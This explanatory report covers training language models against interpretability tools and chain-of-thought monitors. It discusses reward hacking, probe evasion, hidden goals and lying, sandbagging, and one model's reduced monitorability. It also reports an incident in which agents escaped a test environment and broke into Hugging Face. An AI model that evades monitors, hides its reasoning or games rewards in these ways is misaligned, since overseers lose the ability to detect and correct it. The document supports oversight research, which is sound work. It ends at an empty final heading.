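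In a smaller experiment, a tiny model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave higher scores to answers with words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. But in this and five similar tasks, models trained with GRAFT did not learn to prefer the cheats that the monitor missed, even before the deletion. The monitor therefore remained useful, but it read only outputs, so the result doesn't show whether a probe on activations would also have remained useful.

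The explanation based on reward doesn't cover training on fixed examples, where the model doesn't choose what to try. Ward and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding agents. Half the transcripts showed cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the model before this training and for one trained on perfectly filtered data. The researchers ran each method only once, and the differences were small when they didn't tell the models to cheat.

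Absorption could explain this result, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. They also suggest that the forget neurons may already make the unlabelled cheats likely during training, which would leave little for the retain neurons to learn.

GRAFT often does worse than a penalty on the intended task, because the forget neurons also learn from honest attempts and developers lose some useful skills when they delete those neurons. If the policy starts to cheat on every attempt, it has no honest attempts left to learn from. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, and the method might behave differently with language-model judges.

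### Supplying the unwanted trait

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed preventative steering, which steers the model toward an unwanted trait during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. The forget neurons may do the same thing as a side effect.

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces one group of responses that show the trait and one that doesn't, and subtracts the average activations:

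$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Developers can subtract the vector from a finished model to suppress the trait. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during training and remove it afterwards.

In the pirate example, the training program adds 2 to h₁. The sum is then already 2, so the loss is zero and the weights don't change. When the developers remove the vector, the accent disappears. The method doesn't work against backpropagation, because with the vector added, the text no longer trains the model towards the accent. But if the program adds only 1, training makes up the difference by moving the activation to (0.5, 0.5), and the model keeps half the accent after the developers remove the vector.

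Inoculation prompting applies the same principle through the prompt. During training, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt, so the model can learn it as a response to that request rather than as a general rule. They leave the request out when they use the model.

Later tests of steering have been less successful than the original ones. Ward and colleagues computed a vector from cheating and honest attempts at their arithmetic puzzle and added it during training. This reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than it did with GRAFT. Inoculation prompting had similar results.

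### Reading preference data before training

Developers can intervene more precisely if they know in advance what a dataset will teach. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) developed a way to predict this for preference data, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and about 260,000 usable pairs from Dolci, a public dataset. They trained with DPO, as Cundy and Gleave did in their lie-detector study.

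Their procedure has four steps.

1. Run a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair and record how often each feature is active.
2. Combine features that tend to be active together into clusters, since a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, without looking at which answer people preferred.
4. Within each group, measure how much more often each cluster appears in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the data.

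For a group of pairs B and a feature cluster m, the last step gives

$$\Delta_{B,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

where u is positive if the cluster is more common in the chosen answer of pair i and negative if it is more common in the rejected one. Suppose the average u for refusals is −0.3 among pairs about dangerous requests and 0.1 elsewhere. The difference is −0.4, which predicts that training will make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. The comparison with other pairs matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, and a longer answer activates more features of every kind.

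A second version groups the pairs by prompt. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones.

The predictions were tested by training the model and comparing its answers before and after. The first version explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed, and the prompt-based version explained 58%. Prompt-based prediction is harder, partly because many prompt groups each contain only about 0.1% of the data.

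The analysis found that Dolci contains examples of complying with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer such requests after training. The prompt-based version found rarer patterns. In some pairs, the preferred reply flattered a person with a speculative physics theory, and in others it was questionable fan fiction. Training also made the model better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and led it to add more invented web links to answers on sensitive subjects.

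This use puts almost no pressure on the tool, because the tool analyzes the data before training begins. How much pressure there is depends on what the developers do with the results.

### Changing the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues compare four responses available to a developer: filtering the data, adjusting the reward, steering the activations and using an inoculation prompt. They describe all four as "explaining away" a concept. If something else already accounts for the concept, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

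They write the loss for a preference pair, with a correction for the concept, as

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,\Delta_A)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first difference, Δ with the subscript θ, measures how far training has already raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and β scales it. The other, with the subscript A, measures how much better the concept explains the chosen answer than the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

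At the start of training, the first difference is zero, so a pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(λΔ_A). This factor is 0.5 if the concept favours neither answer. If λΔ_A is 2, it falls to about 0.12, which gives the pair about a quarter of its usual influence. Pairs in which people preferred an answer for some other reason keep their usual influence.

This adjustment is less likely to make the tool unreliable than a probe penalty in reinforcement learning. The answers are fixed, so training can't favor new wording that the tool scores incorrectly. In this version of the loss, the concept's score also comes from the model as it was before training, which protects the score in the same way as Goodfire's frozen copy.

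In a first test, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of the training examples. In one case, the model learned to mention goblins, and did so in half its answers on one set of tests. All four methods could substantially reduce the planted traits. Filtering out individual tokens worked less well for traits spread across a whole answer.

The results on Dolci's own faults were more uneven. Training had made the model overuse bold text, tables, emoji, horizontal lines and em dashes. When the researchers targeted one of these habits, the others usually declined too. Their linear probes seemed to detect decorative formatting in general. The sparse autoencoder's features were more specific, but using them reduced the target habit less. Side effects on other habits matter little for emoji, but could matter more if a developer wanted to remove flattery and keep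 politeness.

Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, adjusting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently helped restore refusals of harmful requests without also making the models refuse harmless ones. Inoculation prompting had so little effect that the researchers dropped it from this comparison.

The rare lessons were the hardest to remove. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Training still encouraged questionable fan fiction after the researchers filtered out examples of it. They found many more similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training, and they think the model already had the habit and that related examples were enough to strengthen it. A developer who audits only the latest dataset could miss the source of such a problem.

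### What training did to the refusal direction

In the same experiments, Bhalla and colleagues also measured how these methods affect an interpretability tool, which is rarely done. They computed a refusal vector from the model as it was before preference training, added it at different strengths to each trained model, and recorded how often the model refused.

Training that used the vector to encourage refusals left it with less control over them. A new vector computed from the trained model was also weaker than normal, but the drop was smaller. Refitting the vector therefore corrected the part of the damage caused by the direction having moved, but not the rest. The damage occurred even though the training did not penalise the model for anything the vector detected.

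The researchers blame the result on having added the vector while the model learned from the chosen answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. Because the vector pushed the model towards refusal, the model could fit those answers better by weakening the vector's effect.

The researchers then added the vector on the rejected answers instead. Some of these answers were refusals, and because the vector now accounted for them, training did less to teach the model that refusing was wrong. This restored refusals more effectively, and the vector kept more of its influence, closer to what the researchers saw after filtering the data or adjusting the reward.

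This is the most direct support so far for the principle of not fighting backpropagation, because the same tool degraded less when it worked with the data than when it worked against them. But it covers only one concept, and it measures whether the vector can still cause refusals. A probe that only recognises refusals might degrade more or less than the vector did.

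## Keeping some tools for testing only

Training weakened the refusal vector even though nobody had penalised the model for what the vector measured. A developer who uses interpretability tools in training therefore can't assume they will still work on the finished model, and needs some other check. The usual proposal is to keep some or all interpretability tools out of training.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers hold back when they train a model. A model can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on unseen examples to find out whether it learned anything general. Reinforcement learning on human ratings and similar methods correspond to the training set. Training on ratings might teach a model to look aligned without being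 aligned, but it doesn't train the model to look aligned to a tool that wasn't used in training.

Amodei concludes from this that developers of important production models should be very hesitant to train on features or circuits, because that destroys the tool's independence. He also advises against using the tool too often during one run to decide what to change, because each such use leaks a little information about the test into the training.

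In his reply to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Bronson Schoen points out that developers who train on activations have nothing further upstream to check. He worries that a company will find a technique that seems to solve reward hacking by training on internals, and will use it without a held-out detector it can trust.

### Throwing models away

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott proposes that developers who detect misalignment could discard the model and train another one differently. This is a third option besides pausing AI development and training against the detector, which some people think are the only two.

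In his example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and each idea works 10% of the time. Their alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. However, a small change to the weights is enough to make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while still being misaligned.

Suppose the developers train 100 models and use the test only to discard failures. Of the 10 aligned models, 9 pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, up from 10% before the test. In general, if a share p of candidates is aligned, and aligned and misaligned models pass with probabilities a and f, then

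$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the developers penalise each model during training for failing the test. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is the small change that leaves the model misaligned. Almost every model then passes, and the share of aligned models stays near 10%. MacDermott derives the 50% from Bayes' rule but offers the 10% only as a likely guess, since nobody can be sure how training would go. If good behaviour were easier to learn than evasion, the penalty could produce a much larger share of aligned models.

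He also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person who walks past looks up the translation. Alice and Bob use the same test, but Bob's candidates can prepare for it.

Discarding models that fail a test works less well when the test is weak or aligned models are rare. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott suggests combining several independent detectors. A model would have to pass seven detectors of that quality to have a better than 50% chance of being aligned.

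A commenter objects that the ideas on the list probably succeed or fail together. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. Developers who keep training models until one passes will eventually get a pass, but that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned. They would do better to count the failures. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%. Someone replying under the post agrees that testing helps only where some ideas work and others don't, but doubts that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy.

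### Adding a second test

How much a second test with the same accuracy helps depends on how much its errors overlap with the first test's. If the errors are independent, the second test passes, on average, 8.1 of the 9 aligned models that passed the first test and 0.9 of the 9 misaligned ones, so the share of passing models that are aligned rises from 50% to 90%. If both tests make exactly the same errors, all 18 models pass again and the share stays at 50%.

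Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. If the second test passes half of the misaligned models that got past the first, 8.1 aligned and 4.5 misaligned models remain, so 64% are aligned.

Reaching the 90% figure would take about 11 complete training runs for each model the developers keep, because only 9 models in 100 pass both independent tests. With one test, they would need five or six.

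### How repeated testing wears out a test

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each failed model is replaced by a fresh one from the list. He concedes that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next instead, and aim for the highest score they can get. This can overfit a model to the test, though he says this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

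A fresh candidate has a new chance of being aligned, but an adjusted version of a failed model may not. Suppose developers keep making small repairs to a misaligned model, and each repair leaves it misaligned but gives it an independent 10% chance of passing the test. The model has a 52% chance of passing within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. The repairs have selected for a model that evades the test, even though the developers never put the test in the loss.

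This kind of pressure is much weaker than a gradient. A single pass or fail gives developers at most one bit of information about the test, while a gradient through the test gives a direction for changing every weight. But the information accumulates over repeated tests, which is the reason for Amodei's second rule. His essay also compares interpretability to the scans a doctor uses to diagnose a disease, choose a drug and check how the treatment is going. A developer who follows that routine has to limit the number of scans, or keep one kind for the end.

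*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to a sharp division between training and testing. An ordinary loss already contains many rough proxies for alignment, since most things correlate with it at least slightly. Developers therefore have to decide which proxies are more useful in training and which to hold back for testing. This choice affects how well they can measure alignment and how much they will spend on retraining.

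### Training with one set and testing with another

Goodfire proposes a similar division to answer critics of its plans to use interpretability in training. It would train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. Training tools run at every step, so they have to use little compute, but a test before release happens only once and can be slow and thorough. Goodfire would therefore use sparse autoencoders and similar tools in training. It would reserve for testing activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and AI agents that carry out long interpretability investigations. In its essay, Goodfire calls the proposal hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

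MacDermott's numbers can show what the developers would gain. Suppose they train against the first test and then discard any model that fails the second. The table gives the chance that a model they keep is aligned, which depends on how many models are aligned after training and whether the second test still catches 90% of misaligned models.

| Aligned after training against the first test | Second test still catches 90% | Second test now catches 50% |
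|---|---|---|
| 10% (the training taught only evasion) | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% |

For comparison, holding back both independent tests gives 90%. Training against the first test matches this if it makes half of the models aligned and leaves the second test undamaged. If the training weakens the second test so that it catches only 50% of misaligned models, it has to make about 83% of the models aligned. With half of the models aligned and an undamaged second test, half would pass, so the developers would need about two runs instead of 11. If the training taught models only evasion, the developers would have wasted one of their two tests.

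*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also favours splitting the tools between training and testing, provided that the two sets don't fail in the same cases. Even when a tool reserved for testing catches a problem, the next attempt succeeds only if developers roll the run back far enough and learn what went wrong.

Goodfire accepts that the tools can differ only so much. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they might all fail on a model that violates it. The company therefore puts more trust in activation oracles, which can in principle recognise more complicated representations.

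### Whether the reserved tools survive

Nanda suggests that non-linear probes, probes for other concepts, and activation oracles might keep working after training makes a linear probe unreliable. The simplest option is a new linear probe. Researchers have measured how well some of these tools keep working after such training, but mostly in small experiments.

New linear probes have usually worked well on models trained against a frozen probe. They lost almost no accuracy in the harmfulness experiment described earlier. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* tested two kinds of replacement probe on a model with a billion parameters. The held-out probes were fitted on separate data before training and were not used in it. The new probes were fitted to the model after training. The table gives the AUROC for both kinds.

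| Training | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by a text classifier | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no probe penalty | 0.974 (not used here) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, with a probe penalty | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

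When the gradient passed through the probes, the scores of those probes fell slightly more than the scores of the held-out probes, and new probes did as well as they would have without the penalty. The researchers conclude that developers who can fit new probes have little need to train against ten at once. The preference results fit this conclusion less well, since new probes scored 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten. But each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers call the results noisy.

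*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) also reports that after a model had been trained against a probe, newly trained probes could still detect the relevant content. Stress tests that deliberately teach models to evade detection are less reassuring. In one by Gupta and Jenner, newly trained probes of the same kind failed too.

The first probe misread an obfuscated policy's text from the start, and a new probe would probably still miss the policy. A probe can miss it even if it scores high on harmful or toxic text in general.

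Non-linear probes can detect some patterns that a linear probe can't, and probes for other concepts may use parts of the activations that training did not reward changing. In another stress test, *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to evade probes for harmless concepts also evaded deception probes they hadn't seen in training. Non-linear probes and groups of probes resisted this better, but not fully. Ordinary training may do less damage to probes for other concepts. The monitor in Goodfire's hallucination experiment still worked about as well after training, though this was an easy test because training didn't reward the model for fooling it.

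No one seems to have published a test of an activation oracle on a model trained against a probe, and Nanda says he doesn't know what would happen. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage and deception, explains how an oracle works. Researchers run the model being studied on a text and save its activations. They then give the oracle a question and a row of placeholder words, and replace the oracle's own activations at the placeholders with the saved ones. The oracle has to answer from these activations because it isn't given the text.

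The researchers tested an oracle on eight models that had hidden goals and lied about them. The oracle ranked lies above honest answers fairly well on all eight, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00. But when the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms on 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the models and only 6% (18 of 282) from the eighth, which was trained to underperform at mathematics.

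One possible reason is that the oracle was trained on the original model's activations, and those of the altered models were slightly different from its training data. Developers would face the same problem if they trained a model heavily and then tested it with an older oracle. Fitting a new oracle may not solve it, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can miss particular concepts that remain decodable from the activations. An oracle also shares much of its machinery with the model it examines. *Telling FIBS* raises the possibility of the two colluding, which a simple probe can't do.

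In a more direct experiment, researchers would take models with known hidden misbehaviour and train them against one tool. They would then measure how much the misbehaviour declined and how much worse the other tools became at detecting what was left. Without these measurements, developers can't tell which column of the earlier table applies to them.

### Whether interpretability is good enough to be the test

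Reserving a tool for testing makes sense only if the tool can find something. Nanda doubts that interpretability can do this yet. In early 2026 he wrote that the conclusions of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, did not depend on interpretability. Amodei is more hopeful and bets strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years. His company, Anthropic, aims to use it to detect most model problems by 2027. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues against relying on interpretability for safeguards that must be highly reliable.

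Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026 gives both sides some support. A tool that translates activations into readable explanations helped the auditors diagnose several safety-relevant behaviours and showed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Tools kept for testing are meant to catch such cases, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will pass behavioural tests. But Anthropic presents the findings as case studies and confirmed them with independent methods. The tool was useful for suggesting what to investigate, whereas Amodei's plan requires one reliable enough that finding no problems counts as evidence that a model is safe.

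Researchers have tried to measure this usefulness with auditing games, in which they train a model to hide some behaviour and see whether a tool helps an investigator find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, which the models deny when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that rely only on the model's outputs, particularly those that use other models to write varied prompts.

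*Pando* (2026) removes the chance that a model will explain itself. Its models make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule that researchers trained into them, and an agent has to predict their decisions on new cases. The researchers argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

These games may not predict how well the tools work on problems that arise naturally. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can read a test model. *AuditBench* also found that behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to uncover than those taught through demonstrations. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave obvious traces in the activations, which would make a tool look better than it is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of game and cautions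 that its results may not carry over to natural behaviours.

The 90% accuracy in MacDermott's example would therefore be hard to establish for a real test. *Misalignment classifiers* adds that the same transcript can be misaligned or innocent depending on which model produced it. For example, one model may give a wrong answer on a test of dangerous skills by mistake, while another gives the same answer on purpose. Some cases are clearer, such as when a model tampers with a scoring program and later admits it knew this was against the rules. A detector checked mainly on clear cases could score well and still be poor at finding deception.

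Developers would also have to be willing to discard a model that fails the test. In MacDermott's example, 82 of the 100 models fail and 81 of those are misaligned, so a failure is very strong evidence of misalignment. But if a company believes that 90% of its models are aligned, it would expect 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones out of 100 to fail the same test. It would then be discarding an expensive model that is as likely to be aligned as misaligned. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internals are unlikely, by themselves, to persuade people to take costly action. They could still help researchers understand why a suspicious action was bad, or develop ways to remove misalignment by repeatedly checking against the detector and perhaps training against it. A developer who used the reserved test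 to develop such methods would need a new test.

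## What developers do and what rules have been proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but both have accidentally included it. Companies have published much less about whether they use readings of activations in training.

### Stated practice

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. These graders are language models that score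 the model's attempts, and the scores feed into the reward.

Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published an equivalent statement about its released models, although its researchers proposed the scheme that classifies rewards as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict.

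The clearest public account of how a developer uses activations during training is Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, which describes a monitoring system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns, other models then examine the reasoning and actions, and the system alerts a person if someone may need to step in. OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

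No company seems to have said that it trained a released model with a reward that included a probe reading. But companies publish so little about their rewards that this is weak evidence that none has done so. Monitoring can also affect training indirectly if engineers respond to an alarm by changing the tasks or restarting the run.

### Reasoning graded by mistake

Two posts from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, discuss the known accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* covers Anthropic's accidents. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's own report on its models.

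| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a separate earlier error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Opus 4 | No figure given |

Unlike the others, the exposure in Opus 4 seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning.

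The 8% error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward function received. If 8% contain reasoning, the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of episodes. To find rare errors, a program could change only the reasoning in many episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

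In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly not putting such pressure on its models' reasoning. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when reasoning was being graded, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that OpenAI had itself graded reasoning by mistake.

OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have added about deploying the models.

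The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare admissions. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning these goals while still having them, and the general measure would barely change. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something like this.

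In this scenario, the pressure falls on 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which appears to be a slip.) Redwood argues that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share may exceed the training in most published experiments on this question. The corrected share is ten times smaller, which weakens the argument, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published the size of its runs. OpenAI also ran its own experiments, and all but one put more samples under pressure than the accident did in any released model. The experiments found no large changes in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, though rare admissions might change at a different rate.

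Redwood thinks campaigners and company staff would be wrong to focus too heavily on this kind of accident. Training on outputs also changes the reasoning, and developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on reasoning that has already become less informative. Either practice could affect the reasoning more than a small amount of accidental grading does.

### A less readable model

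OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning.

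The overview gives no cause for the decline, but one possibility is Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, running activations through the same layers repeatedly, and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the publication that broke the story for causing undue alarm. If the design is responsible, a developer could keep every grader from seeing the reasoning and still lose some ability to monitor it.

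The decline also makes OpenAI's favourable results for Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A weaker monitor could produce the same improvement with no change in behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks, a monitor that catches 80% of cases flags 1.6% of tasks, while one that catches 40% flags 0.8%. A weaker monitor is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's monitors also have access to actions and Astra did better on other alignment tests. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment.

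### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026, people who want to reserve interpretability for testing criticized Goodfire's plans for intentional design. Nanda defended research on training with model internals, but one critic replied that Nanda had misdescribed the objection. The critic objected that Goodfire would help frontier companies use internals in training for money, which would damage the tools those companies need for auditing.

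Others doubted that Goodfire's technical approach avoids the usual problem. One commenter argued that splitting a gradient into labelled parts and choosing among them would be safe only if people could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

Tom McGrath, the Goodfire co-founder who wrote the essay on intentional design, accepts that using the same tools for training and testing creates a tension. In the essay, Goodfire compares its methods to genetic engineering, where some early fears proved justified and others didn't, and argues that researchers should test the fears before ruling anything out. Goodfire says it aims to learn science from specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, and isn't trying to build a general superintelligence. But it also says it wants its methods to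 be relevant to frontier models, so it doesn't rule out frontier developers as customers.

Nanda said he would be surprised if Goodfire planned to sell training methods to frontier companies. He had talked to people at Goodfire, which already had clients for its scientific work. One commenter called this a relief but added that it remained to be seen who the customers were. A critic still couldn't see what else would justify a valuation above $1.2 billion. Nanda thought investors might be making a speculative bet, or that Goodfire might sell to customers who train their own open models.

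In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor, debug and align training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good independently.

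The critics were therefore right that a frontier developer would want Goodfire's help with training. The agreement doesn't show that OpenAI rewards models based on their internals, which was the critics' main fear. But if researchers repeatedly adjust a run in response to Goodfire's findings, those findings become a less independent test, as Amodei warned.

### How much it would cost

Nanda expects no immediate danger, mainly because frontier training systems are complicated, highly optimised and expensive to break. He predicted that companies would change them to use model internals only if the gains were large and there was serious political will.

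A commenter on Nanda's post asked why a company couldn't just run a probe and add its output to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". Developers could read the activations while the model generates text, which requires changing the text-generation software. Or they could run the finished text through the model again and read the activations then, which is simpler but takes more computation.

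A rough calculation suggests that the second option, running one more forward pass (the computation from input to output) to read the activations, adds only about 25% to the computation. Writing a text takes about one forward pass for each token, and the update that follows takes about as much computation as three. The extra pass therefore raises the total from four to five. It may add less than 25% to the time, because a model can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

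Another commenter estimated that the change would take them a few days at most. A probe needs very little memory or computation, so it shouldn't disrupt the rest of the system. Nanda expected regularly retraining the probe to be much more awkward, but the commenter didn't think that would be hard either.

Reward models are another reason to expect that using probes in training would take little extra work, since many reward models are already little more than a probe on a network's last layer. Developers know how to send text to a second network and get a number back, and they could use Goodfire's frozen copy of the original model in the same way. But an ordinary reward model, like the frozen copy, reads its own activations and not the policy's, so long experience with reward models is little evidence of what happens when the policy's own activations determine the reward.

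The commenters' estimates seem more plausible for a fixed probe used as a reward. If they are right, engineering difficulty won't keep probes out of frontier training for long, so any restraint will have to come from company policy or outside rules.

### A ban on training against the tools

The simplest proposal is Mowshowitz's rule that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on the method it used to produce them or on the tool that examines that method. The rule's main attraction is that people can check compliance without measuring obfuscation. If changing the reasoning changes the reward while the output stays the same, the company has broken the rule.

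The rule would also forbid some training that seems to make reasoning easier to monitor, such as Anwar and colleagues' reward for informative reasoning. In a December 2026 post, they report that the reward also helped on models whose reasoning had not been degraded, making both chain-of-thought monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe answers. Mowshowitz's wording prohibits this reward because it depends on the reasoning. OpenAI's guideline might allow it because the score comes from the model's own output probabilities rather than from a grader that reads the text.

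OpenAI's guideline is also narrower in that it only keeps reasoning away from graders. It would not stop a company from adding a probe's output directly to the reward.

### Publishing the earlier version

One commenter has proposed a more permissive rule. A company could train against interpretability tools once, at the very end, if it ran its safety evaluations on the version from before that step. It would also have to make the earlier version as widely available as the new one, and trust the new one no more than the old. For high-stakes work, it could run both side by side, because the new version would probably have fewer bad intentions and the old one would be easier to catch misbehaving.

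This protects the evaluation well if the last step never makes a model worse, but an evaluation of the old version can't detect problems that the last step introduces. A company would also have to withdraw both versions if the old one misbehaved, and the commenter doubts that companies would do so.

If the last training step removed a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks, releasing the earlier version would give attackers a model willing to help them. Giving outside assessors access instead would keep much of the benefit with less risk, and OpenAI's new agreements include some training checkpoints. The earlier version may also be an imperfect comparison if the company trained it on text from models that had already gone through such a step.

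### Evidence from an unused tool

A third approach would let a company train on a model's internals once tests with a tool kept out of training show that the method reduces misbehaviour. Goodfire takes a similar position, calling for extensive testing before such methods are used on frontier models.

Such a rule is stricter if it requires a more sensitive test. Suppose a model admits to a bad intention in 0.1% of its attempts, and a developer wants to know whether training has suppressed the admissions. If the developer reads 1,000 attempts after training and finds no admissions, that is only weak evidence of suppression, because there was a 37% chance of finding none even if the rate had not changed. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5%. A useful rule would therefore require the developer to state the smallest change its test could have detected.

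Even a large sample can't show whether the intentions disappeared along with the admissions. Finding out requires a tool that can detect the intentions some other way, and Nanda says he has no lie detector he trusts. A strict version of the rule would bar companies from training on internals at all for now, while a loose version could be satisfied with a weak test that finds nothing.

### Who has to prove what

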